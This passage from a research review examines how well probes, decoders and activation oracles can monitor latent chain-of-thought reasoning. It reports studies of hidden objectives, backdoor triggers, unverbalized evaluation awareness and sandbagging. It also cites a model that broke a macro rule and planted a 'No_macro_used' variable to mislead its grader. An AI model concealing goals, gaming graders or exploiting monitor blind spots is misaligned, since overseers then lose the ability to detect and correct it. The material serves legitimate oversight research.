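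The choice of 50 as the divisor matters because it lets some multiplications erase information. Multiplying by 25, for example, gives a remainder of 0 for any even total and 25 for any odd one, so only whether the total was odd or even affects later steps. The model can therefore often predict the answer from the last few numbers alone. With a prime divisor, such as 41, no multiplication in the task loses information, so the answer depends on every step. Accuracy fell sharply with prime divisors, and even the last intermediate value was no longer readable, so the readable chain disappeared on the problems that most required the model to track every step.

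### Does the model use the steps that researchers decode?

Deleting latent steps is the simplest way to test whether a model needs them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped latent reasoning after zero to five steps by inserting its end marker, then compared the answer with the one given after six steps. On logic puzzles, the models needed on average at most 4% of their latent steps before the answer stopped changing. On arithmetic, Coconut needed 69% on GPT-2 and 23% on Llama, while CODI needed 54% on GPT-2 and 38% on Llama. Models that reasoned in text needed more than 90% of their written steps on arithmetic.

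They also replaced each latent step with its average over many problems, which removes anything specific to the question. This lowered arithmetic accuracy by 5.8 to 31.5 percentage points but changed accuracy on logic puzzles by at most 0.2 points. One of their two logic datasets, PrOntoQA, has a shortcut that may explain why logic accuracy barely changed. At each fork in the chain of categories, the correct path leads to the category that the question mentions most often.

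Even on arithmetic, a model can learn to answer without latent steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could answer directly, reason in text or reason in latent steps, so that all three modes had the same training data. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22.1% with latent steps and 22.4% without. Latent steps raised CODI's score by 5.9 points on GPT-2 but lowered it by 2.4 points on Llama. Much of the apparent benefit of latent reasoning may therefore come from training on written solutions.

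Aswal and colleagues give the strongest reason not to treat a readable number as an explanation. One of their control models, called pause-as-thought, follows Coconut's training stages but uses fixed, learned tokens in place of latent steps, so it never feeds a hidden vector back into itself. The logit lens still found correct intermediate results in it more often than in CODI. Yet the control model relied on those results less than CODI did, since removing the pause tokens lowered its arithmetic accuracy only from 26.4% to 21.4%, while removing CODI's latent steps lowered its accuracy from 41.8% to 25.6%.

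A second variant kept Coconut's recurrence but drew examples from other training stages 30% of the time. It scored 39.1% on arithmetic without its latent steps and 30.8% with them. Ramjee mixed training stages at the same rate when building the MoralChain model, so it would be worth checking how much that model's latent steps affect its actions.

These controls show that finding a number is not enough, but latent steps can still carry enough information to override a different question, at least on tasks where the model relies on them. Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a second problem with a different answer, then inserted activations from the first problem at various positions. On arithmetic, inserting them at all the latent steps together restored the first answer better than any other insertion for Coconut and CODI, but on logic puzzles it restored nothing.

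Earlier work on CODI, which Dilgren and Wiegreffe build on, linked this kind of effect to particular numbers. On three-step problems, the third and fifth latent steps held the two intermediate results. Accuracy did not change when the researchers replaced either step with an average vector from problems with the same intermediate result, but it fell when they used vectors from problems with different results. This is the best evidence that a decoded number can be the one the model uses, though all the problems came from 20 templates with the same three-step structure.

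A number can also remain readable after the model has stopped using it. In the two-calculation task with remainders, the intermediate value was readable at all six latent steps. To find where the model used it, the researchers blocked the answer position from accessing the latent steps and the markers around them, then unblocked one step at a time. Unblocking any one of the first four steps recovered most of the accuracy, but unblocking the fifth or sixth did not. A decoder would have reported the right value at those last two steps, though the model apparently no longer needed it there.

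Latent steps also may not depend on one another in order. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set individual latent steps to zero in Coconut and CODI models of up to 4 billion parameters and measured the effect on later steps. Each step in written reasoning mostly influenced the next one, but the influence of a latent step often skipped over several steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early step to the last. Even if every step is decoded accurately, a numbered list of them could therefore misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

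Zeroing a latent step changed 10–20% or more of the answers for several models on GSM8K, but mostly under 10% on commonsense questions. The larger models' answers changed less often. These models may depend less on latent steps, or be better at recovering when one is missing.

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Coconut on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the latent steps between unrelated multiple-choice questions and did the same with written reasoning. The table gives accuracy before and after the swaps.

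| Model | Latent steps | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 62.8% → 43.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.7% → 40.6% | 75.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3% → 69.9% | 75.2% → 37.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4% → 71.0% | 70.5% → 23.7% |

If latent steps from a different question work just as well, a question's own latent steps can't contain much reasoning about it. But the models learned latent reasoning from PrOntoQA, a dataset that doesn't require it, and were tested on questions about other subjects. The result may therefore reflect this training more than what latent steps can do in larger models.

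### Can one latent step hold several candidates?

Hao and colleagues claim that Coconut searches several paths at once. Researchers call this superposition, meaning that one vector encodes several possible next steps. If the claim is right, translation would be harder, because a decoder that named only the most likely path would leave out the alternatives.

A logic puzzle might state that every dax is both a wug and a zug, that every wug is a blicket, and that Rex is a dax. The solver must decide whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. A model searching in superposition should encode both "wug" and "zug" at first, then "blicket". Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, looked for this pattern in a Coconut model based on GPT-2, but the final answer dominated from the start. The model seems to have worked out the answer while reading the question and then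 copied it through the latent steps.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results support this reading of the original evidence. Hao and colleagues had found that Coconut's first latent step favoured one candidate but gave some probability to others, which they interpreted as a narrowing search. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the favoured candidate was already the model's final answer. Aswal and colleagues saw the same pattern in their pause-as-thought model, which has no recurrence.

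Superposition does seem to occur under some conditions. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also trained models from scratch on a simplified version of the puzzles, without first training them on ordinary text:

| Model | Accuracy with latent steps | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 12 layers, already trained on text | 99.0% | 96.6% |
| From scratch, 2 layers | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| From scratch, 4 layers | 96.2% | 16.0% |
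| From scratch, 8 layers | 80.7% | 62.8% |
| From scratch, 12 layers | 61.6% | 63.0% |

In the two-layer model, latent steps gave the most probability to the correct next category but also gave substantial probability to the wrong neighbours. The four-layer model behaved similarly, but the models with 8 and 12 layers showed no such search and gained much less from latent steps, or nothing. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that a model with more layers can find a shortcut within a single pass. They also think that training on text makes models settle on one token in their last layers, which would make superposition less likely in a latent reasoner built from an existing language model.

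Their evidence from a larger model fits that explanation but concerns a different method, Soft Thinking, which feeds the model a weighted blend of the vectors for several likely tokens without retraining it. In QwQ-32B, replacing the blend with the single most likely token left the activations almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996. The blends were usually close to a single token anyway, and where they weren't, the alternatives were often punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ways to solve the problem.

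The evidence now favours the view that Coconut models built from GPT-2 use shortcuts rather than parallel search. None of these experiments tested a large model trained from the beginning to reason in latent steps, which could behave differently.

### Recurrent-depth models

There is much less to report on models that loop through their layers. A loop revises the vector at one position instead of producing a series of separate latent steps, which poses a different problem for a decoder. The logit lens may treat an unfinished state as if it were ready to become a token.

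The available evidence concerns Huginn. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* found little sign of structured hidden steps in the model. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's review, that study also found evidence that Huginn doesn't gradually refine an answer, and the tokens it decoded with the logit lens became less meaningful as depth increased. Geiping and colleagues had observed that Huginn's hidden states follow distinctive geometric paths as it loops. These paths suggest that the loops do something structured, but a monitor can't use them to work out what the model is thinking about.

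The high recovery rates on Coconut and CODI are therefore weak evidence about looped models. Huginn also does better when it writes out its working, so researchers may have failed to find hidden steps in it partly because few exist. A better test would use a task where more loops clearly improve the answer and researchers know the intermediate results in advance.

### Why arithmetic is probably the easy case

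Coconut and CODI learned latent reasoning from written solutions, and in most of these experiments both started from models trained on text. This training may be why their latent steps still resemble words and numbers. The remainder task provides some direct evidence. The readable intermediate values remained when the researchers removed only the part of CODI's training that matches the student's activations to the teacher's, but disappeared when they also removed the teacher's written solutions.

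A developer could train latent reasoning by rewarding correct answers, without showing the model how to write out its reasoning. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may not work on models with weaker ties to language. Their results already vary with the model and training method. Moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered forward chaining's success by up to 49 percentage points for Coconut, but changed it by at most 8 points for CODI. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

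Forward chaining also depends on features of arithmetic that most reasoning lacks. Each step must produce one predictable result using a small set of known operations, and every number must fit into a single token. The results must also differ from one another so that the researchers can tell which step they have changed. Many steps in a logic puzzle can only result in true or false, so different equations would give the same prediction. A plan to mislead a user would be even harder to test this way, because an investigator could change the user's request and see whether the decoded plan changed, but would have no formula for predicting the new plan.

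The weaker results on wrong answers are a particular problem for monitoring. Readable latent steps can reveal an ordinary mistake, as they did for Bailey's allowance. But the method worked best when the model followed a standard solution and got the right answer, which is when monitoring is least needed. When steps behind a wrong answer are missing, the model might have skipped a calculation or used a method the search doesn't recognise, or the logit lens might be unable to read the information. Without a known solution, an investigator would struggle to tell which of these had happened.

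Nearly all of these recovery results come from the logit lens. Aswal and colleagues mention an extension of the Jacobian lens to latent-reasoning models, which might read steps that don't match the model's output vocabulary. They also cite a case in which ordinary Jacobian-lens readouts suggested a strategy that interventions didn't support. A more fluent decoder, such as an activation oracle, would still need the same controls, including comparisons with models without recurrence and tests of whether changing the decoded content changes the model's behavior.

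## Which dangerous contents would each approach miss?

A linear probe misses any danger unless someone named it in advance and collected examples of it. A decoder can report content nobody asked about, which is the main argument for full translation. But it can miss content it has no words for, content that appears only at a layer it doesn't read, and concepts its training taught it to ignore. The experiments that revealed these gaps used models that work in text, so applying the results to latent steps is partly inference.

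### Dangers that nobody named

GPT-2 Small, the basis of many Coconut and CODI models, produces activations with 768 entries, and each probe reduces them to one weighted sum. Even with 100 probes, an activation could change in at least 668 independent directions without changing any of the scores. Most such changes are probably harmless, but the probes would miss a harmful plan that lay entirely in those directions. A probe can also miss the kind of danger it was trained to detect. The general deception probe caught at most 1% of Mistral's false denials of hazardous knowledge.

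A decoder doesn't require anyone to guess the danger first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the autoencoder's explanations referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language the model would switch to well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign prompt with a response in the original language, and they later found such examples. Nobody would have built a probe in advance for "this user is really a Russian speaker", although training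 one is easy once someone has got the idea from an explanation.

In a case closer to what a safety monitor needs to catch, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a training task but used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. Its written output didn't explain this, but the text decoded from its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. A deception probe might have caught this too, since deception is a danger people already look for.

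Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether readings about graders reflect something the model uses. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt showed that even numbers earned a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and changed the model's activation to match, as in their rabbit-to-mouse experiment. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The effect is fragile, and they could not reproduce the original behaviour through the public version of the model.

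An automated monitor benefits less from this openness than a human investigator does. A grader has to read the translated text and decide whether to raise an alarm, and one told to look for deception may miss everything else, just as a deception probe would. The grader's instructions are much easier to broaden than a probe's weights, but a grader told to flag "anything worrying" still has to recognise an unfamiliar danger when it reads about one.

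### An audit of a hidden objective

The best test so far of the decoder's advantage is an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 deliberately trained to have a secret objective. The model tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. Reward models are the automated graders that score a language model's responses during training. The model's training began with synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were innocuous, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. An auditor succeeds by identifying the root cause, that the model knowingly exploits its graders' errors.

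In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which introduced this kind of target, three of four research teams found the objective without knowing about it beforehand. Their methods included searching the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this task depended on access to that data. Because a real auditor may not have any incriminating data to find, they ran an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could question the target and use interpretability tools but not see the training data. They also trained the tools on generic text that didn't mention the Oxford paper.

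According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs, compared with under 3% for agents without one. In a typical success, the agent got the target model to put chocolate in a recipe, decoded activations across the response, and found explanations describing the behaviour as a known reward-model bias. Agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features. Its features covered individual biases, including chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

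The result supports the claim that a decoder can reveal something nobody asked about, though the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs. The test also favoured the autoencoder, because its two halves started as copies of the target and so had already learned the contents of the documents about the Oxford paper. The explanations sometimes named the study even when the prompt was as general as "What is your hidden goal?" The verbalizer may therefore have recalled some of this from its own weights instead of reading it from the activation. An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use the information either way, but a monitor needs to know what the model was reasoning about in a particular latent step.

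The grading may also have improved the autoencoder's results. The researchers found that the existing rules gave too little credit to evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause and adjusted the rules until the automated grader's verdicts matched their own on 22 reports. This seems reasonable, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of earlier audits.

The autoencoder raised success rates when the agent could search all the training data. When the agent could search only the first-stage documents, which included the Oxford material, ordinary search worked well and the autoencoder didn't improve the results. It also didn't help agents find significantly more of the individual biases.

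The reported comparison doesn't include a linear probe. An auditor would already have to suspect the model's objective to use a probe for "exploiting a known grader error". A general deception probe might have reacted to the model's concealment, which would not have identified the objective but could have helped an auditor decide where to look.

### Content that a decoder has no words for

The target model in that audit had been given a description of its secret in ordinary English. Other dangerous content, such as the hidden triggers that concern Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, may have no such description. A probe might detect that content better than translation would, since Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes worked without any description of the trigger.

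Ramjee's MoralChain model would be a good test of this because its arming trigger, T, has no meaning outside the experiment. A decoder might describe the armed state as immoral, mention an unfamiliar token, or leave the state out. The problem could get worse if latent reasoning comes to include the non-verbal thinking that Geiping and colleagues hope for.

A decoder can sometimes catch content that a linear probe would miss, because it can process an activation non-linearly and so detect information that depends on how several features combine. In the proposed version of MoralChain with two triggers, for example, a decoder could combine the trigger and the topic even if the model had stored them separately. The decoder would then report a conclusion that the model itself might not have reached. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbalizer could make inferences like this.

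An autoencoder also has little reason to mention anything that is the same in every activation. Suppose each activation is

h = c + v

where c never changes and v varies from one activation to the next. The reconstructor can learn c once and add it to every output without any help from the text. If it estimates v as v̂, the error is

|h − (c + v̂)|² = |v − v̂|²

Describing c in the explanation therefore does not lower the verbalizer's training loss. This follows from the form of the loss, if we ignore the initial rescaling of activations to length one, and is not an experimental finding. A permanent goal would probably also affect v whenever the model acted on it. In the hidden-objective audit, explanations mentioned reward models most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, so at least that objective was not equally present at every token.

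### The right secret at the wrong layer

The successful autoencoder in the audit read a layer just before the middle of the model. When the researchers trained autoencoders two-thirds of the way up, the depth they used for their main Claude autoencoders, the explanations mentioned individual biases but never reward models. Their usual choice would therefore have missed the root cause. They knew to look lower because earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias there, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that guidance.

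Their poetry experiment supports the same conclusion. Replacing an activation in Opus 4.6 with one reconstructed from the edited "mouse" explanation did not change the rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, where the autoencoder read the layer at which earlier work had located rhyme planning.

What a probe detects also depends on which layer it reads, but a developer can train one for every layer with little effort. A Coconut model passes each latent step through all its layers again, so a monitor can read activations from any layer, and a plan might be readable in only some of them. In a looped model, the monitor also has to choose which loop to read. Azizi and colleagues found that the direction associated with refusal changed from one loop to the next.

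### When an oracle learns to ignore a concept

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an activation oracle on the model it will monitor can make it worse at reading that model's secret, even though such training ought to help. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words. "Cooperative" versions gave hints without saying the word, and "strict" versions refused attempts to extract it. They then trained an oracle on each version's activations and asked it to name the hidden word.

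The effect was clearest for cooperative models fine-tuned only on the word game. The second column also counts close clues and associated words, as judged by Claude Sonnet.

| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word recovered | Word or close associate recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A version hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A version hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

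All three oracles read the same kind of model, so the secret word was available to each of them. Bersia and Gaintseva also found that a linear probe could recover the word from inside the failing oracle, which seemed to receive the word and then suppress it while forming an answer. They located the problem in the oracle's middle-to-late layers, where it turns what it has read into words.

One plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle trained on but was almost never the right answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. This resembles the constant component that training does not reward an autoencoder for describing, although the two training methods differ.

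The probe results call for caution because the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so a probe could partly be detecting which model it was applied to instead of the word itself. The oracles' blind spot was also smaller on strict models, which were harder for every oracle to read. Even on those models, training on the matching model gave no reliable advantage.

For text models, the table suggests that developers could avoid this problem by training the oracle on the original model and using it on the fine-tuned one. This is harder for a Coconut model because the original text model has no latent steps to train on. A developer would probably use latent steps from the model they wanted to monitor, and the oracle might learn to ignore a harmful goal present in all of them. An early training checkpoint could be a better source of latent steps. Planting a harmless secret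 in a copy of the model would at least show whether the oracle can report something that is always present.

A probe is less likely to develop this blind spot because it is trained on examples that contrast the presence of a concept with its absence, though someone still has to know which concept to contrast.

### Oracles on questions a probe can already answer

If the danger is already known, oracles have not yet proved more accurate than probes. Bauer and colleagues gave their oracles extra training on narrow tasks from a published set of difficult interpretability problems, but the oracles consistently did no better than simple linear probes. The extra training also did not improve the oracles, though Bauer and colleagues suggest it might help more capable ones.

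Oracles make more sense for open-ended questions, where there may be no single property to label. In one test, Bauer and colleagues asked why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's own when it answered the same question from the full text. An oracle that reads latent steps one at a time could miss content spread across them, but a six-step chain is short enough for the oracle to read all at once.

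The wording of the question can also make an oracle miss something, whereas a fixed probe applies the same test every time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned some of their verbalizers into oracles and found that simple changes in phrasing moved evaluation scores by about 10% in either direction. Asking "Why did the assistant answer with this?" was not equivalent to asking whether it had acted out of ethical concern.

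### Evaluation awareness without an answer key

Evaluation awareness is a useful test case because both kinds of tool can look for it and models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable as evidence of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who read only the transcripts might have concluded that the newer model was less likely to suspect an evaluation.

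Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but did not say so. In each transcript, they decoded the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response into explanations, then had a language model check each explanation for this suspicion. They flagged the transcript if any explanation showed it. The language model's grades agreed with those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. It counted "this is a safety evaluation context" as awareness, but not a remark that a problem was in the style of a particular exam.

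Nobody can observe what the model really believed, so the researchers made changes that should raise or lower its suspicion:

| Change | Expected effect on the flagged share | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare evaluations with real use | Higher on evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations; 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts flagged |
| Add or subtract a direction associated with testing | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
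| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

Both flagged coding transcripts were conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers treat the 4% rate as a rough noise floor. On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never mentioned a test in its own text. Anthropic reports 16% for a test of destructive coding behaviour and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% for ordinary conversations on its website.

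In the blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged fewer transcripts than a grader that read the model's text, so it missed suspicion that the model had stated openly. This was partly due to sampling. If only 1% of a response's tokens carried the suspicion, 50 random tokens would include at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. But the researchers also decoded tokens right next to the written statement and found no suspicion in those explanations, so reading every activation would not have fully solved the problem. A Coconut chain with six latent steps removes the need to sample, but a decoder can still omit what a step contains.

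The three changes also leave some doubt about what the autoencoder measured. Realistic rewriting changes the text, so an autoencoder that only tracked test-like wording would produce the same drop. Adding a testing direction puts testing-related content into the activation, so we should expect the explanations to mention it. The results show that the readings move with features that should affect suspicion, but not whether the model had concluded, on a given transcript, that it was in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare conditions, and say that a flagged rate of 20% does not mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

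### A model organism that marks its own suspicions

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create the missing ground truth. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, which reasons in text, to put a section sign (§) in its final response whenever it believes it is in an evaluation. It learned this from about 164,000 synthetic documents describing X100, a fictional family of models that behave this way. After this training, the model also wrote at length about whether it was in a test and whether to use the marker, so the researchers cut those passages from its reasoning and trained it on the edited versions.

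A language model judge found remarks about questions seeming like tests in 10.1% of the original model's reasoning traces and 3.4% of the model organism's. Remarks about the user intending to test the model fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. More generally, training a model against a monitor can make that monitor less effective.

How often the marker appears depends strongly on how the system prompt describes the model's situation. Each column below gives the share of responses with the marker.

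| Test set | Told only that it is an X100 model | Also told it is in an evaluation | Also told it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 63.2% | 83.3% | 0.9% |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 14.8% | 62.1% | 0.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 94.3% | 0.0% |
| Agentic Misalignment (simulated workplace dilemmas) | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

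The researchers then tested whether existing tools could predict the marker from activations before the model wrote it. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model so that none could learn what the marker meant. They built four of the ten probes from contrasting prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and the other six from sentences in which the original model had expressed suspicion. For the Jacobian lens, 22 readouts measured how strongly an activation favoured different lists of words, such as "benchmark" and "graded" rather than "customer" and "authentic". They asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"

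All three methods worked best at the last token before the model begins its reasoning. These are the AUROCs there for the best version of each:

| Test set | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests with added test cues) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (requests with placeholders that hint at a test) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
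| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

The probe and the lens did fairly well on real conversations, but no method beat chance on Triggers. The BBH results mean little because every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. The medians are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best versions using these same test sets.

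The results look even weaker against simple baselines. Twelve directions unrelated to evaluation had an average AUROC of 0.523 at the same token, but their 95th percentile was 0.692, higher than the best probe's median. With the oracle's special training switched off, the best of 18 readouts still had a median of 0.580, so the training added little.

Readings taken later, during the written reasoning, were mostly near chance, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to catch suspicion as it develops over a chain. Ramjee's probe also declined from the first latent step to the sixth, but the experiments differ too much to suggest a common cause.

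One probe direction influenced the marker but failed to predict it. On WildChat, the direction, built from 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, had an AUROC of 0.477. Pushing the activations along it towards deployment lowered the marker rate from 14.8% to 0.9%, and pushing them towards evaluation raised it to 37.5%. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without predicting when it will occur on its own. Nguyen and colleagues found roughly the reverse for sandbagging. Their probe could distinguish contexts, but steering along it barely restored accuracy.

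### How good is the marker as a label?

The marker is better evidence of whether a model thinks it is being tested than the source of the prompt, because a model can mistake an exam question for an ordinary request. But the marker mostly tracks one kind of evaluation awareness, which is noticing that a question looks like a test. When the original Qwen model had remarked on this, the organism used the marker 72.4% of the time on the same prompt, compared with 16.5% otherwise. When the original had suspected the user of testing it, the organism used the marker only 10.6% of the time, compared with 23.7% otherwise.

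That second kind of suspicion matters more for safety tests, because a model that suspects someone is checking whether it will cause harm has a reason to behave differently, while one that recognises an exam question may not. The organism rarely marks harmful requests unless the prompt tells it about an evaluation, and it almost never marks the simulated workplace dilemmas even then. A missing marker could mean that the organism didn't recognise the test, or that its training didn't teach it to apply the rule in that setting.

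The label may also be unstable from one run to the next. Donnelly and colleagues used a single response per prompt because the overall marker rates barely changed across eight repeats. But the overall rate can stay the same even if different prompts receive the marker each time. On 200 EvalAwareBench prompts, the rate averaged 11.9% with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. If every prompt had an 11.9% chance of receiving the marker in each repeat, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points. For BBH, the observed standard deviation was 1.1 points and the expected one was 3.4, so its labels seem to depend much more on the prompt.

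Much of the EvalAwareBench label could be random, though eight repeats give only a rough estimate. The activation just before the reasoning starts is the same in every repeat, so no tool could use it to predict the random part of the label. Low scores may therefore partly reflect this randomness rather than the tools. Averaging the marker over many responses to each prompt would give a fairer target.

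Every tool was built on the original model, and the organism's training may have moved the relevant direction, so the tools could have missed information that was still present. A probe trained on the organism's own markers would help to show whether the information had moved or was absent. It might learn to predict the marker instead of the suspicion behind it, so its score would be an upper limit on a monitor's performance, not a fair estimate of it. If even that probe failed on Triggers, the activation would probably contain no simple signal.

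Donnelly and colleagues did not test a natural language autoencoder, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no comparable label for Claude. Their opposite conclusions about detecting hidden evaluation awareness therefore rest on different tools, models and standards of proof. Running an autoencoder for Qwen3.5-27B on the model organism's activations, with several responses to each prompt, would show whether it can predict the labels that the probes missed.

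## How many false alarms would each raise when every latent step is checked?

A monitor that checks every latent step can raise a false alarm at any of them. In a six-step chain, the chance of a false alarm is at most six times the chance at a single step. In a chain of a thousand steps, even a detector with a very low false alarm rate per step can raise too many false alarms to be useful. False alarms accumulate in the same way for decoders, which also sometimes describe things that are not in the vector. Another model then has to decide whether the description is alarming.

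### From one step to a whole chain

Suppose a probe wrongly flags a harmless latent step with probability a, and its errors at different steps are independent. The chance that it flags none of L harmless steps is (1 − a)^L, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − a)^L

| False-positive rate per step | 6 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
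| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

By the same formula, to flag only 1% of harmless chains, a probe can have a false-positive rate of 0.17% per step if the chain has six steps, but only about 0.001% (one in 100,000) if it has a thousand. At the lower rate, a developer would need to test about a million harmless steps to see ten false positives.

Coconut and CODI chains are at the short end of this range. A looped model could be far beyond the long end. Huginn, running 32 rounds per token, passes through 6,400 states in a 200-token answer. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per state and errors were independent, nearly every harmless answer would set off an alarm.

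False alarms at different steps almost certainly aren't independent. However they are related, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of a at each step has a rate between a and L·a over a chain of L steps. For six steps at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 0.6%, so the figure that assumes independence is close to the worst case. For a thousand steps, the range is 0.1% to 100%, and the 63% in the table is unreliable until someone measures how the errors cluster.

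False alarms probably cluster by chain. A Coconut model computes every latent step from the same question, so a question that causes a false alarm at one step is likely to cause them at others. Suppose the probe flags no steps in 99% of harmless chains but flags 10% of the steps in the remaining 1%, all of them stories about swindlers. The average rate is 0.1% per step, and the share of harmless chains with at least one false alarm is 0.47% for six steps and only about 1% for a thousand. But the same people receive all the false alarms, and a novelist whose long chain triggers one will probably trigger another by trying again.

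Ramjee's MoralChain probes wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless baseline chains at the first of six latent steps and 8.3% at the sixth, the lowest rate of the six. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever any of the six probes fired would flag at least 41% of harmless chains if the probes' errors were independent, but could flag as few as 9.4% if the errors overlapped completely. Ramjee reports each step separately, so the combined rate is unknown.

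### Averages, chain thresholds and several probes

A monitor could average the scores instead of raising an alarm at the highest-scoring step. Averaging dilutes a brief signal, as it did with long prompts, but it also lets random errors partly cancel, which allows a lower threshold. This comparison assumes that harmless scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, that errors are independent, and that each rule flags 0.1% of harmless six-step chains. The table shows how many standard deviations the score must rise for each rule to catch half of the harmful chains.

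| Where the danger appears | Highest step | Average of steps |
|---|---|---|
| In one of the six steps | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Equally in all six | 2.4 | 1.3 |

With a thousand steps, a danger present in only one step would have to raise that step's score by 4.8 to trigger an alarm under the first rule, and by 98 under the second, which averages the steps. Averaging is therefore reasonable for short chains if the danger persists, but terrible for detecting a brief signal in a long chain.

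Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar trade-off when they averaged activations from Qwen3-8B, a text model, before decoding them. In versions of the model trained to hide a secret word, the descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, so averaging over a wider window made it steadily harder to recover. In versions of a clerical task where the model had made up a record, a wider window helped until it became longer than the made-up passage.

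A developer can control the false-alarm rate per chain without assuming that steps are independent. The developer runs the monitor on many harmless chains, records the highest score in each, and chooses a threshold that only 1% of these maxima exceed. This accounts for the length of the chains and the correlation between steps. If 3,000 harmless chains produce no alarms, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%.

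The harmless chains used to choose the threshold have to resemble real traffic. One of the linear probes that Kramár and colleagues tested on Gemini flagged harmless conversations about security more than five times as often as it flagged long harmless prompts. A threshold chosen on arithmetic chains could lead to a similar increase in false alarms when users ask about passwords.

Running several probes multiplies the number of readings again. Sixteen probes, one for each kind of deception that Natarajan and colleagues distinguished, would take 96 readings from a six-step chain. If each reading had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, the probes would flag 9.2% of harmless chains, compared with 0.6% for a single probe. Probes for related dangers will share many of their errors, so the real figure should be lower. Developers can also put the scores on a common scale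 and set one threshold on the highest score from any probe. This limits total false alarms, but each added probe tends to lower the recall of the others.

### When almost every chain is harmless

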